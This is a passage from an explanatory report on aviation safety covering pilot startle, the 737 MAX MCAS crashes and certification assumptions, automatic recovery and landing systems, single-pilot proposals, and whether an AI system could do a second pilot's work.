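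Pilots' reasons for not using the method are perhaps more informative. In *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, an interview study at the same airline by Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, pilots described a strong urge to act. One said, "I acted immediately and forgot to think". Others did not realise they were surprised, or did not want to admit it in what one called a "tough-guy culture". The researchers call this the startle paradox: the more stress pilots are under, the more they need the method and the harder it is to start using it.

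Pilots said the method fitted poorly into upsets and emergency descents, in which they have to carry out memorised actions at once and oxygen masks make it hard to talk. Vlaskamp and colleagues recommend practising the method in such situations so that pilots learn when to begin it. After an upset, that means recovering the aircraft first and then using the reset to prepare for what comes next. They also suggest dropping the steps of pushing back into the seat and tensing the muscles.

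### Whether training can remove startle

Masson writes that suppressing the startle reflex is physiologically impossible. He also reports that scenario training alone cannot "inoculate" pilots against surprise, because nobody can predict which events will cause it. On this view, training can only improve what pilots do after the reaction begins.

Diarra and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that varied, unexpected simulator scenarios could extinguish fear-potentiated startle, the stronger reflex people have when they are already afraid. This doesn't directly contradict Masson, since a pilot could keep the reflex but lose the fear that amplifies it. However, the 2018 experiment on varied practice offers little support for the idea. The two groups' startle ratings did not differ significantly in the main test, and their averages were identical in the unrelated airspeed test.

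It is hard to tell whether training weakens startle. If true startle is as rare in flight as Pooley thinks, an airline could train its crews for decades without seeing enough cases to find out. Simulators can produce more cases, but the people in them know they are safe.

### What the rules require

European rules require airlines to address startle and surprise in crew resource management training, upset prevention and recovery training, and evidence-based training, according to Masson's January 2026 account. Crew resource management training teaches crews to work together and use all the help available. Evidence-based training builds exercises around the skills that accident and flight data show pilots need. The rules do not prescribe any of the four routines. EASA funded the work on Unload-Roll-Power but offers it to airlines as inspiration, and according to a disclaimer in NLR's report,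 the agency has not endorsed the report's views.

US rules address startle and surprise less directly. Since March 2019, federal regulations have required airlines to give pilots simulator training in full stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed. The FAA's recommendations on startle and surprise are in a 2015 advisory circular on upset training. A circular describes an acceptable way to meet the rules but does not bind airlines by itself.

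Other requirements encourage predictable practice. To keep flying an aircraft type, pilots must pass checks that use standardised scenarios, so that examiners can hold everyone to the same standard. Airlines can meet this requirement with equally predictable training. An airline that wants varied practice has to find simulator time beyond what the checks require, and those sessions may also have to make up for the hand-flying and navigation practice that pilots lose to automation.

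## Relying on the pilot to correct the automation

Manufacturers design airliners on the assumption that trained crews will correct certain failures. When engineers assess a new system, they list the ways it can fail and rate the severity of each. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody responded can still get a mild rating if the engineers expect the pilots to deal with it. The argument has four premises:

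1. The crew will notice that something is wrong.
2. They will identify the failure.
3. They will choose the right action.
4. They will act in time for it to work.

The failure is tolerable, provided all four are true on the same flight. If crews complete each step 95 percent of the time, given that they completed the earlier ones, they complete all four only about 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

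The rating determines how often the failure may happen. Under the usual guidance for airliners, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one should occur no more than about once in a billion. Suppose a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours will destroy the aircraft unless the crew corrects it. To keep crashes down to one in a billion hours, crews could fail to correct it only once in 10,000 times. The experiments on surprised pilots had about 20 people each, too few to establish such a low failure rate, and errors in them were far more common.

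Engineers don't normally make this calculation. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of safety recommendations, cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method of estimating how likely human error is with a particular design. Without such an estimate, engineers tend to treat the pilot's response as a yes or no in the assessment.

### What MCAS did

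The argument failed in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the wing was at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's angle sets the aircraft's trim, and if the trim is wrong, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing on the control column to fly level.

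MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and one of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. A pilot could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On both accident flights the left sensor read too high, by about 21 degrees on Lion Air and 59 degrees on Ethiopian, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

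### What Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It expected them to trim away the force on the column immediately and, if the movement continued, to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, then trimming with a hand wheel. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

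Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but the testers only moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. They did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement, so the pilots got none of the other alerts that reading would have caused.

The assumed response time was four seconds. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX. The JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the figure to guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it just over one degree, which a pilot could overcome.

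Test pilots deliberately wait those seconds before recovering from a fault they know is coming. Manufacturers seem to have used this delay to predict how quickly an airline pilot would respond to an unexpected fault. The JATR team found no studies to support that use. The three-second part of the delay dates back to at least the 1960s, when crews were expected to watch their autopilots constantly. Airline pilots in Casner's simulator study took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

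The US House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot in the company's own simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the condition as "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test data to as early as 2012. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing later decided that pilots could respond in four seconds or less, which helped to put the failure in the "major" class. One slow response is weak evidence about the average pilot, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, with the alerts included. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

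### Three flights with the same fault

A false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS on both flights that crashed and on the Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before its crash. All three crews noticed within seconds that something was wrong, but identifying the problem was much harder because the faulty sensor also fed other systems. Each indication below makes sense by itself, but most of them suggest a problem somewhere other than the stabiliser.

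| What the crew saw or felt | What it suggests by itself |
| --- | --- |
| The captain's control column vibrates (the stick shaker) | The aircraft is close to a stall |
| "IAS DISAGREE" | An airspeed display is wrong |
| "ALT DISAGREE" | An altimeter is wrong |
| "FEEL DIFF PRESS" (reported on the Lion Air flights) | The system that gives the controls their artificial feel has a fault |
| The trim moves nose-down, stops and starts again | The stabiliser has run away, or the normal automatic trim is working |

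According to the accident timeline by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain of Lion Air 610 called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed about a minute after take-off. Later he asked for the checklist, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. Ten seconds after the first officer began reading it, the flaps were fully up and MCAS activated again. While he read, he also had to answer the controller, who kept assigning new headings. The airspeed displays did disagree, so the pilots were working on a real problem, but MCAS was the more immediate threat to their lives.

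Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped when the captain trimmed the other way, then started again. He countered it more than 20 times in about six minutes, then handed control to the first officer. The KNKT timeline includes no record of him explaining what he had been doing with the trim. The table shows the activations that followed. Lower trim numbers mean more nose-down trim, and the setting was 5.4 when the first of these activations began.

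| MCAS starts (UTC) | MCAS trims nose-down for | Trim setting after that | Pull on the column | First officer trims nose-up for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given | 1 second |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 5 seconds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

In total, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was going down. He was pulling hard on the column, which is a natural response, but only the trim switches or the cutout switches could have stopped the force he needed from growing. The flight data recording ended at 23:31:54.

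The Ethiopian crew got further. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, so they seem to have identified the problem and chosen the procedure Boeing expected. But the stabiliser was still set well nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. The data suggest that someone had turned the motor back on by about 32 seconds before impact. The crew trimmed nose-up twice, very briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

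### Why the earlier Lion Air crew survived

The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the stick shaker active throughout. After several MCAS activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the switches to cutout, and when he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once. This confirmed the cause, so he set them to cutout again, and the crew finished the flight by trimming with the hand wheel.

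They may also have had help from an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat. *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) cites two unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said this pilot diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. If this account is right, the flight is weaker evidence for Boeing's assumption than it seems, because the assumption concerned two pilots flying the aircraft without a third who was free to watch.

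The crew's success did not protect the next crew. After landing, they reported some of the alerts but did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it was not available on this aircraft.

None of these pilots had read about MCAS in their manuals, either. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to it. The company had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. In 2013, an internal email warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

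### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered in its assessment how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to include those alerts in their assessments, and to develop tested methods for checking manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. It also wanted systems that show the crew which action to take first when many alerts appear. The report compares the MAX crews' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, where the messages didn't lead the pilots to the right procedure either.

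The JATR team recommended that designers eliminate hazards where possible, instead of relying mainly on pilots to deal with them. It also found a gap in the certification process. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA examines the changed parts and whatever the changes affect. It therefore did not examine the angle-of-attack sensors, which affected MCAS but were neither changed nor affected by it.

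A Boeing official who met American Airlines pilots after the first crash rejected the charge that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, saying that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". Treating the pilot as a backup is reasonable in principle, but a backup should be independent of the failure it covers. The sensor fault that set off MCAS also impaired the pilots' ability to act as a backup, because it gave them false alarms and several other problems to deal with.

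A safety assessment has to cover the pilots who actually fly the aircraft, and an expert crew's success can't show that ordinary crews will manage. The procedure worked on the earlier flight, and a critic could argue that better crews would have used it sooner. The NTSB said its recommendations did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so they neither support nor rule out that criticism. The KNKT did record weaknesses in both Lion Air pilots' training histories. But in testimony to Congress, Endsley (2019) argued that training can't overcome poor design in the long run, and cited a re-creation of another automation-related accident in which ten of 12 pilots made the same error.

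The two sides also disagreed about how much pilots need to know. After the first crash, the FAA deleted references to MCAS from a draft directive to airlines because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. It wanted them to recognise a runaway stabiliser without troubleshooting. Endsley replied that the symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway, so the directive left pilots with a poor mental model of the system. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigation's finding that the crew had no immediate indication linking the stabiliser movement to the procedure, which supports her view.

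### Certification since the crashes

Boeing changed MCAS before the MAX returned to service. The FAA (2021) reviewed problems including the system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. The new version compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

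A US law passed in December 2020 made more general changes. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move important controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritise. Congress later exempted two MAX versions still awaiting approval, but required safety improvements to the MAX family.

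In 2024 the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments, a change the JATR team had criticised as overdue. Its guidance still lets manufacturers count on the crew to correct a failure if they can do so in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. Manufacturers can therefore still rely on pilot intervention in their safety arguments in 2026, but they have to disclose more of the basis for it. Neither the law nor the rule replaces the four-second figure with one measured on airline pilots.

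### The accidents that pilots prevent

Pilots routinely correct faults, but accident statistics don't count the flights on which they succeed. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, argue that this omission makes people look like a liability. Human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents, and some companies cite this figure as a reason to remove pilots. But a working group of regulators and industry found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights, and nearly all of those flights end normally. Replacing pilots without knowing what they contribute could make flying more dangerous.

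Aviation investigators study the flights that end badly and hardly look at the ones that don't. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to the opposite gap in a Second World War decision about where to armour bombers. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that reinforcing the places where returning bombers had bullet holes would overlook the aircraft that were hit elsewhere and did not come back.

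A widely quoted calculation combines the two percentages. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from a pilots' union, starts with 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016:

*629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800 flights with a malfunction that pilots handled, per accident*

*125,800 ÷ 0.80 = about 157,000 such flights per accident involving human error*

ALPA calls this a thought exercise. Holbrook and Null use the same kinds of input in a NASA presentation, and the British pilots' union BALPA describes the result as a NASA study's estimate.

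The arithmetic is correct, but the result compares every malfunction the crew had to manage, whether or not the aircraft was in danger, with only the errors that contributed to an accident. A failed pump with a working spare counts as much as an engine fire. The result is therefore not a ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused. The 20 percent comes from the working group's earlier observations, and Holbrook and colleagues did not measure it again.

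Even if only one malfunction in 1,000 would have become an accident without the crew's response, pilots would still have prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error. The numbers would be equal only if the fraction were one in 157,000. Nobody knows the real fraction. The calculation also excludes the times pilots avoid storms, question bad clearances and catch each other's mistakes.

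Holbrook and colleagues looked for better evidence by interviewing pilots and tower controllers and searching flight recordings for helpful actions. On one approach, a pilot reset the speed early and avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. They also cite an analysis of more than ten million arrivals, of which only 12.4 percent fully followed the published vertical and lateral path. Many of the other arrivals may have departed from it as a sensible adjustment to weather or traffic, but the tracks alone don't show why. The study shows that pilots take helpful actions and that researchers can find some of them, but it doesn't show how many accidents those actions prevent.

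Researchers can measure a pilot's contribution more directly in a simulator, because they can choose which faults occur. NASA and the FAA did this with hydraulic failures in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. According to *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, the general belief that pilots are important cannot be verified from existing records, because so few data exist on the accidents that crews avert. Such a test can estimate how well crews handle particular failures, but not how often those failures happen in service.

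This evidence is compatible with the MAX accidents, because pilots can have an excellent overall record and still do very badly with one poorly presented fault. Only one of the three MAX flights that had the fault survived, and pilots' success with other failures, such as pump failures, doesn't improve those odds. On Qantas flight 32, five pilots had a controllable aircraft and well over an hour to think. An assessor who wants to rely on the crew should therefore ask how much time they will have, and what they will see, with the particular failure being assessed.

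### Automation as the backup

Some systems reverse these roles, so that the pilot flies and the automation intervenes if the pilot fails to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is barely room left to avoid a crash, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

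The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a high-g turn over Arizona and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before he could. The Air Force and the developers have credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. This is strong evidence that it helps, since several of those pilots could not have saved themselves, but the count leaves out any needless activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

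Emergency automatic landing systems operate for longer. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland for a small aircraft in 2020. It can start when a passenger presses a button or when it detects an unresponsive pilot. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands and stops the engine.

The first complete use in a real emergency that Garmin has confirmed was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers aboard landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The operator said that the system had engaged automatically and that the pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, had decided to leave it on. The system nevertheless broadcast radio messages saying that the pilot was incapacitated. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but one success can't establish how reliable it is, and these pilots might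 well have landed safely themselves.

A function that acts only at the last moment is easier to justify than one with general authority over the pilot, because the alternative is so bad. If *p* is the chance that the aircraft would crash without help, then:

*expected benefit = p × harm of the crash − (1 − p) × harm of an unneeded intervention*

When a fighter has only a second or two left to pull up, *p* is close to 1, and even a rough recovery is better than none. If the system took over 30 seconds earlier, it would mostly interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway. The late trigger also leaves pilots in charge of all normal flying, so they keep their practice and rarely have to wonder what the automation is doing. Engineers can also test a single manoeuvre much more thoroughly than a system that can make many different manoeuvres at any time. Autoland has to do more, but a pilot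 who is able to fly can switch it off.

A narrow purpose does not by itself make an automatic intervention safe. MCAS also had a single function, intended only for unusual conditions, but it acted on one sensor's reading alone and could repeat its command indefinitely. On both accident flights, *p* was close to zero when MCAS first activated, because the aircraft was not about to stall, and the harm from the unneeded intervention was the loss of the aircraft.

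## What the second pilot contributes

An F-16 pilot who blacks out depends on the aircraft's equipment, but an airline pilot has a colleague in the next seat. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from the British aerospace research body ATI, shows how cockpit crews have shrunk, from four on the de Havilland Comet of 1952 to three on the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 and two on the Airbus A350 of 2015. Manufacturers have proposed having only one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. How much that would reduce safety depends on what the second pilot does.

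### What the pilot in the other seat does

The second pilot most obviously contributes labour. In the engine failure timeline, when one pilot was flying by hand, the two had 125 seconds of work to do in one minute, and a pilot alone would get through less than half of it.

A second pilot also catches errors:

*errors that remain = errors made × (1 − share the colleague catches)*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pilot selects the wrong mode on 10 flights in 1,000 and the second pilot catches 80 percent of those errors, leaving two uncaught. This check can fail, as it apparently did on the MD-88 that climbed past 5,000 feet.

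Pilots monitor each other as well as the aircraft. A pilot who is startled or absorbed in a single fault may not realise it, but a colleague can notice a missing reply or a frozen hand. Two of the startle routines, Unload-Roll-Power and the Reset Method, therefore include a check on the other pilot.

If one pilot collapses, the other takes over. Airline pilots also train to spot subtle incapacitation, in which a colleague is still sitting upright but has begun to behave oddly or make illogical inputs.

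### Two proposals for smaller crews

In reduced-crew operations, two pilots work together for take-off, climb, descent and landing, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way, with help from more advanced automation, staff on the ground or both.

Pilots already take short naps during cruise. European guidance limits this "controlled rest" to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes for the pilot to wake up properly. Reduced-crew operations would extend the pilot's absence to between two and two and a half hours.

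Manufacturers argue that cockpit automation can already support one pilot through long stretches of cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training can make up for the missing second pilot. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. With one pilot at the controls during cruise, airlines could use fewer pilots, and those pilots might get more sleep.

The case for single-pilot operations rests largely on money and staffing. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues wrote in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* that reduced-crew or single-pilot operations could cut operating costs without reducing safety if properly implemented. Puca and Guglieri (2024), in *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, add an expected pilot shortage and growing air traffic as reasons. Some early forecasts were much too optimistic. UBS analysts thought long-haul flights could have smaller cockpit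 crews from 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Air Cargo Considers Single-Pilot Jets as Autonomous Flight Nears* (2018).

### Removing a pilot from a Boeing 737

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes an experiment by Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, working with the FAA, who published an overview in 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew between Denver and Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with a standard cockpit and no new technology. They flew with two pilots, with one pilot alone, or with one pilot flying while the other sat "resting", unable to see or hear what was going on. The resting pilot could return to duty about two minutes after the call for help.

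On uneventful flights, pilots rated their workload almost the same whether they flew alone or with a colleague, yet they rated the safety of flying alone as unacceptable. They were probably thinking about what would happen if something failed.

The researchers then introduced six failures. Workload during these failures was significantly higher for lone pilots than in either of the other arrangements. When workload got too high, pilots dropped tasks and made errors. Two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path.

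Two of the failures show where a colleague helped. In the first, a shaft driving one of the generators broke, and the crew had to find the right checklist among several plausible ones (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*). In the second, both generators failed at night, leaving the pilots with no autopilot and as little as 30 minutes of battery power (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*). Six crews or lone pilots flew each failure in each arrangement.

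| Result | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken shaft: ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Broken shaft: safety rating (1 is fully acceptable, 7 fully unacceptable) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Both generators: workload out of 100 | 64 | 65 | 74 |
| Both generators: landed at the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

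The differences in safety ratings were statistically significant, but the difference in workload after the generator failure was not.

The choice of airport is perhaps the most interesting result. Denver was the obvious place to land but had thunderstorms and low cloud. Grand Junction had much better weather, and the controller was supposed to mention it if a crew asked. All six lone pilots chose Denver almost at once without looking for anything better. Three of the two-pilot crews asked about the weather elsewhere. Their decisions took longer, but having a second person gave them the capacity to question the obvious choice.

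Bailey and colleagues reported that everyone completed a safe landing, but that overstates how well some of the landings went. After the generator failure, one pilot flying alone landed without flaps at 200 knots, about 60 knots too fast, and ran off the side of the runway before getting back onto it. One of the reduced crews also ran off the side after a very hard landing. Having a second pilot did not solve every problem, since no crew of any size managed the cabin pressure properly.

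With six flights per arrangement, one unusual pilot can shift a result considerably. The pilots also had a professional interest in the answer, so their safety ratings are weaker evidence than their flying. The experiment favoured reduced crews because the resting pilot came back within minutes and had probably not been deeply asleep. But it also put both smaller crews at a disadvantage, because the cockpit was designed for two. It shows what happens if an airline simply removes a pilot, which is not quite what manufacturers propose.

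### Waking the other pilot

EASA commissioned a broader study of reduced-crew operations that included two simulator experiments, a pilot survey and reviews of earlier research. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two.

The pilot at the controls keeps a seat belt fastened throughout and can't leave to use the toilet, although healthy pilots go at average intervals of just over two hours. In one of the experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Pilots said they were bored, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

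Whatever replaces the second pilot has to detect the lone pilot's incapacitation about as quickly as a colleague would. Rutten et al. cite a 1971 study in which colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a subtle simulated incapacitation. Rutten et al. found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait an average of seven and a half minutes to be found. Cargo flights, which UBS expected to be the first to adopt smaller crews, may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

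A lone pilot must respond to an equipment failure with nobody to cross-check the decision. During a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned. The autopilot is supposed to be on throughout, so an unexpected change of speed or attitude probably means it has failed, disconnected or received a wrong setting. Such a change is likely to startle the lone pilot, and no colleague would be there to notice the reaction.

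The resting pilot may not be much help at first. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues therefore say that the waking pilot should not immediately take control or help make decisions. But most pilots in the experiments struggled to follow a fixed recovery period, and they thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to stay out of an emergency. People are also poor judges of their own grogginess. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have only about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

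The simulator results on sleep inertia were less worrying. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had woken from rest less than three minutes earlier. However, few crews took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it hard to start working as a team again.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that reduced-crew operations could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. They identified incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main obstacles. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so this conclusion doesn't prove that the manufacturers' plans are unsafe. But the proposal's supporters had the burden of showing equal safety and had not met it.

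The study also weakens the financial case. Rutten and colleagues saw no sign that regulators would let a two-pilot crew work longer hours. Without that change, they expected extra equipment and training costs but no savings.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) is an initial survey of the risks of flights with only one pilot aboard. EASA reached the same conclusion about these flights as about reduced crews, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

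### Where manufacturers, airlines and unions stand

EASA has paused its work on allowing smaller crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in cockpits first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links the pause to union opposition. That opposition may have contributed, but EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change.

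Airbus had worked towards certifying the A350 for one pilot during cruise, according to CNN's *Why airplanes might soon have just one pilot*, published before the European study ended. Cathay Pacific confirmed it was among the airlines involved but called the project conceptual and said it had no plan to reduce the two-pilot minimum on its existing aircraft. AFM expected Airbus to continue its research after the pause.

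Merlin Labs made the AI system that flew Muntean's Cessna. Its chief executive, Matthew George, told Muntean in 2026 that the company wanted to put AI alongside human pilots and was not "flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes".

Pilot unions reject both proposals. Jason Ambrosi, president of the North American union ALPA, told Muntean in 2026 that technology would "never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft". The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, has argued before the UN's aviation body that automation can help two pilots but cannot compensate for a missing one. ALPA points out that US rules still require at least two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger or cargo aircraft.

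### When a second pilot doesn't help

Unions have defended larger crews before. In the late 1960s, ALPA argued that the Boeing 737 needed a flight engineer as well as two pilots, in case of incapacitation or high workload, according to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*. The 737 now flies with only the two pilots. *Single Pilot Commercial Operations*, a Delft thesis, observes that a larger crew is not necessarily safer, and that each past reduction in crew size was possible because better technology allowed a new division of tasks.

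A second person can also do harm. A colleague who notices an error but defers to the captain leaves it uncorrected. At Tenerife in 1977, a Boeing 747 captain began his take-off while another 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said it was, and nobody stopped him. The collision killed 583 people.

Crew members can also share a mistaken idea. Three pilots were in the cockpit as Asiana flight 214 got too slow, and the whole crew of Eastern flight 401 became absorbed in a landing gear light. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

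The expectation of help can also delay action. After the shaft failure, the reduced crews took about 240 seconds on average to start a checklist, compared with about 100 seconds for both the lone pilots and the two-pilot crews. All but one of the reduced crews had waited for the resting pilot. All six lone pilots declared an emergency, but three of the 12 crews with two pilots aboard did not, and those three never discussed it. Each pilot may have expected the other to bring it up. The difference could easily be due to chance, though, because all three omissions would fall among those 12 crews about 27 percent of the time even if the crew arrangement had no effect.

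These are good reasons to train crews to speak up, but they don't make a strong case for removing the second pilot. In the invented example above, the colleague's presence would cancel the benefit of the checking only if it raised the first pilot's wrong modes from 10 to 50 per 1,000 flights. The history of smaller crews is also a limited guide, because two pilots could still check each other after airlines removed the flight engineer. According to *Enhanced ground support*, which describes NASA research, crews have not shrunk further largely because two pilots "mitigate each other's failures".

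### Could an AI system do the second pilot's job?

The answer differs from one contribution to another.

| Contribution | What equipment can do now | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing tasks | Fly the route, and in Merlin's tests handle the radio | Tasks nobody planned for, such as inspecting a damaged wing from the cabin |
| Cross-checking | Compare predictable entries and actions with set limits | Questioning a judgement, such as the choice of airport |
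| Noticing a colleague's state | Measure eyelid closure as a sign of drowsiness | Reliable detection of subtle incapacitation, confusion or fixation |
| Taking over | Land some small aircraft automatically | An equivalent proven on airliners with serious faults |

Of the second pilot's contributions, sharing tasks is the most promising one to automate. Software could find the checklist, calculate the landing distance and look up the weather at every airport within range, which the lone pilots in the generator experiment neglected to do. But an assistant that depends on the aircraft's power and sensors might fail when they do. In that experiment, the pilots lost the autopilot, the weather radar and one radio when they most needed help.

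Cross-checking requires independence. An AI system that received the same false angle-of-attack reading as MCAS might make the same error. A person reads the same instruments but also has other evidence. Several pilots in the NASA experiment said that in a real aircraft they would have felt the pressure change in their ears. An AI system with separate sensors could be a useful check, but its developers would have to show that it catches errors pilots miss without raising too many false alarms.

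Noticing a colleague's state is much harder to automate. Cameras can track a pilot's eyes, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere with the tracking, and a pilot fixated on one fault can look much like one who is concentrating properly. A human colleague can ask a question and judge the answer. An AI system could also ask questions, but judging whether a tired pilot's reply makes sense is a different task from processing a controller's instructions.

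Before taking over, an automated system would have to judge whether the pilot is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among older airline pilots at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If a system wrongly judged a healthy pilot incapacitated once in 10,000 hours, it would make about 100 false judgements for every real case of this kind. Drowsiness and partial incapacitation are more common, and the system could help with those too. But designers would still have to let a healthy pilot overrule it without letting a confused pilot do the same. A second pilot can often find out whether the other is incapacitated by asking if they are all right.

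## What it means for an AI system to be a member of the crew

Two pilots divide the tasks between them, but they also tell each other what they are about to do, change the plan when one of them objects, and check that they share the same understanding of the situation. Calling an AI system a teammate implies that it can do some of this too. Human-AI teaming here means that a person and an AI system share a goal and adjust their work to each other. An AI assistant that doesn't meet this definition can still be useful.

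### What teamwork requires

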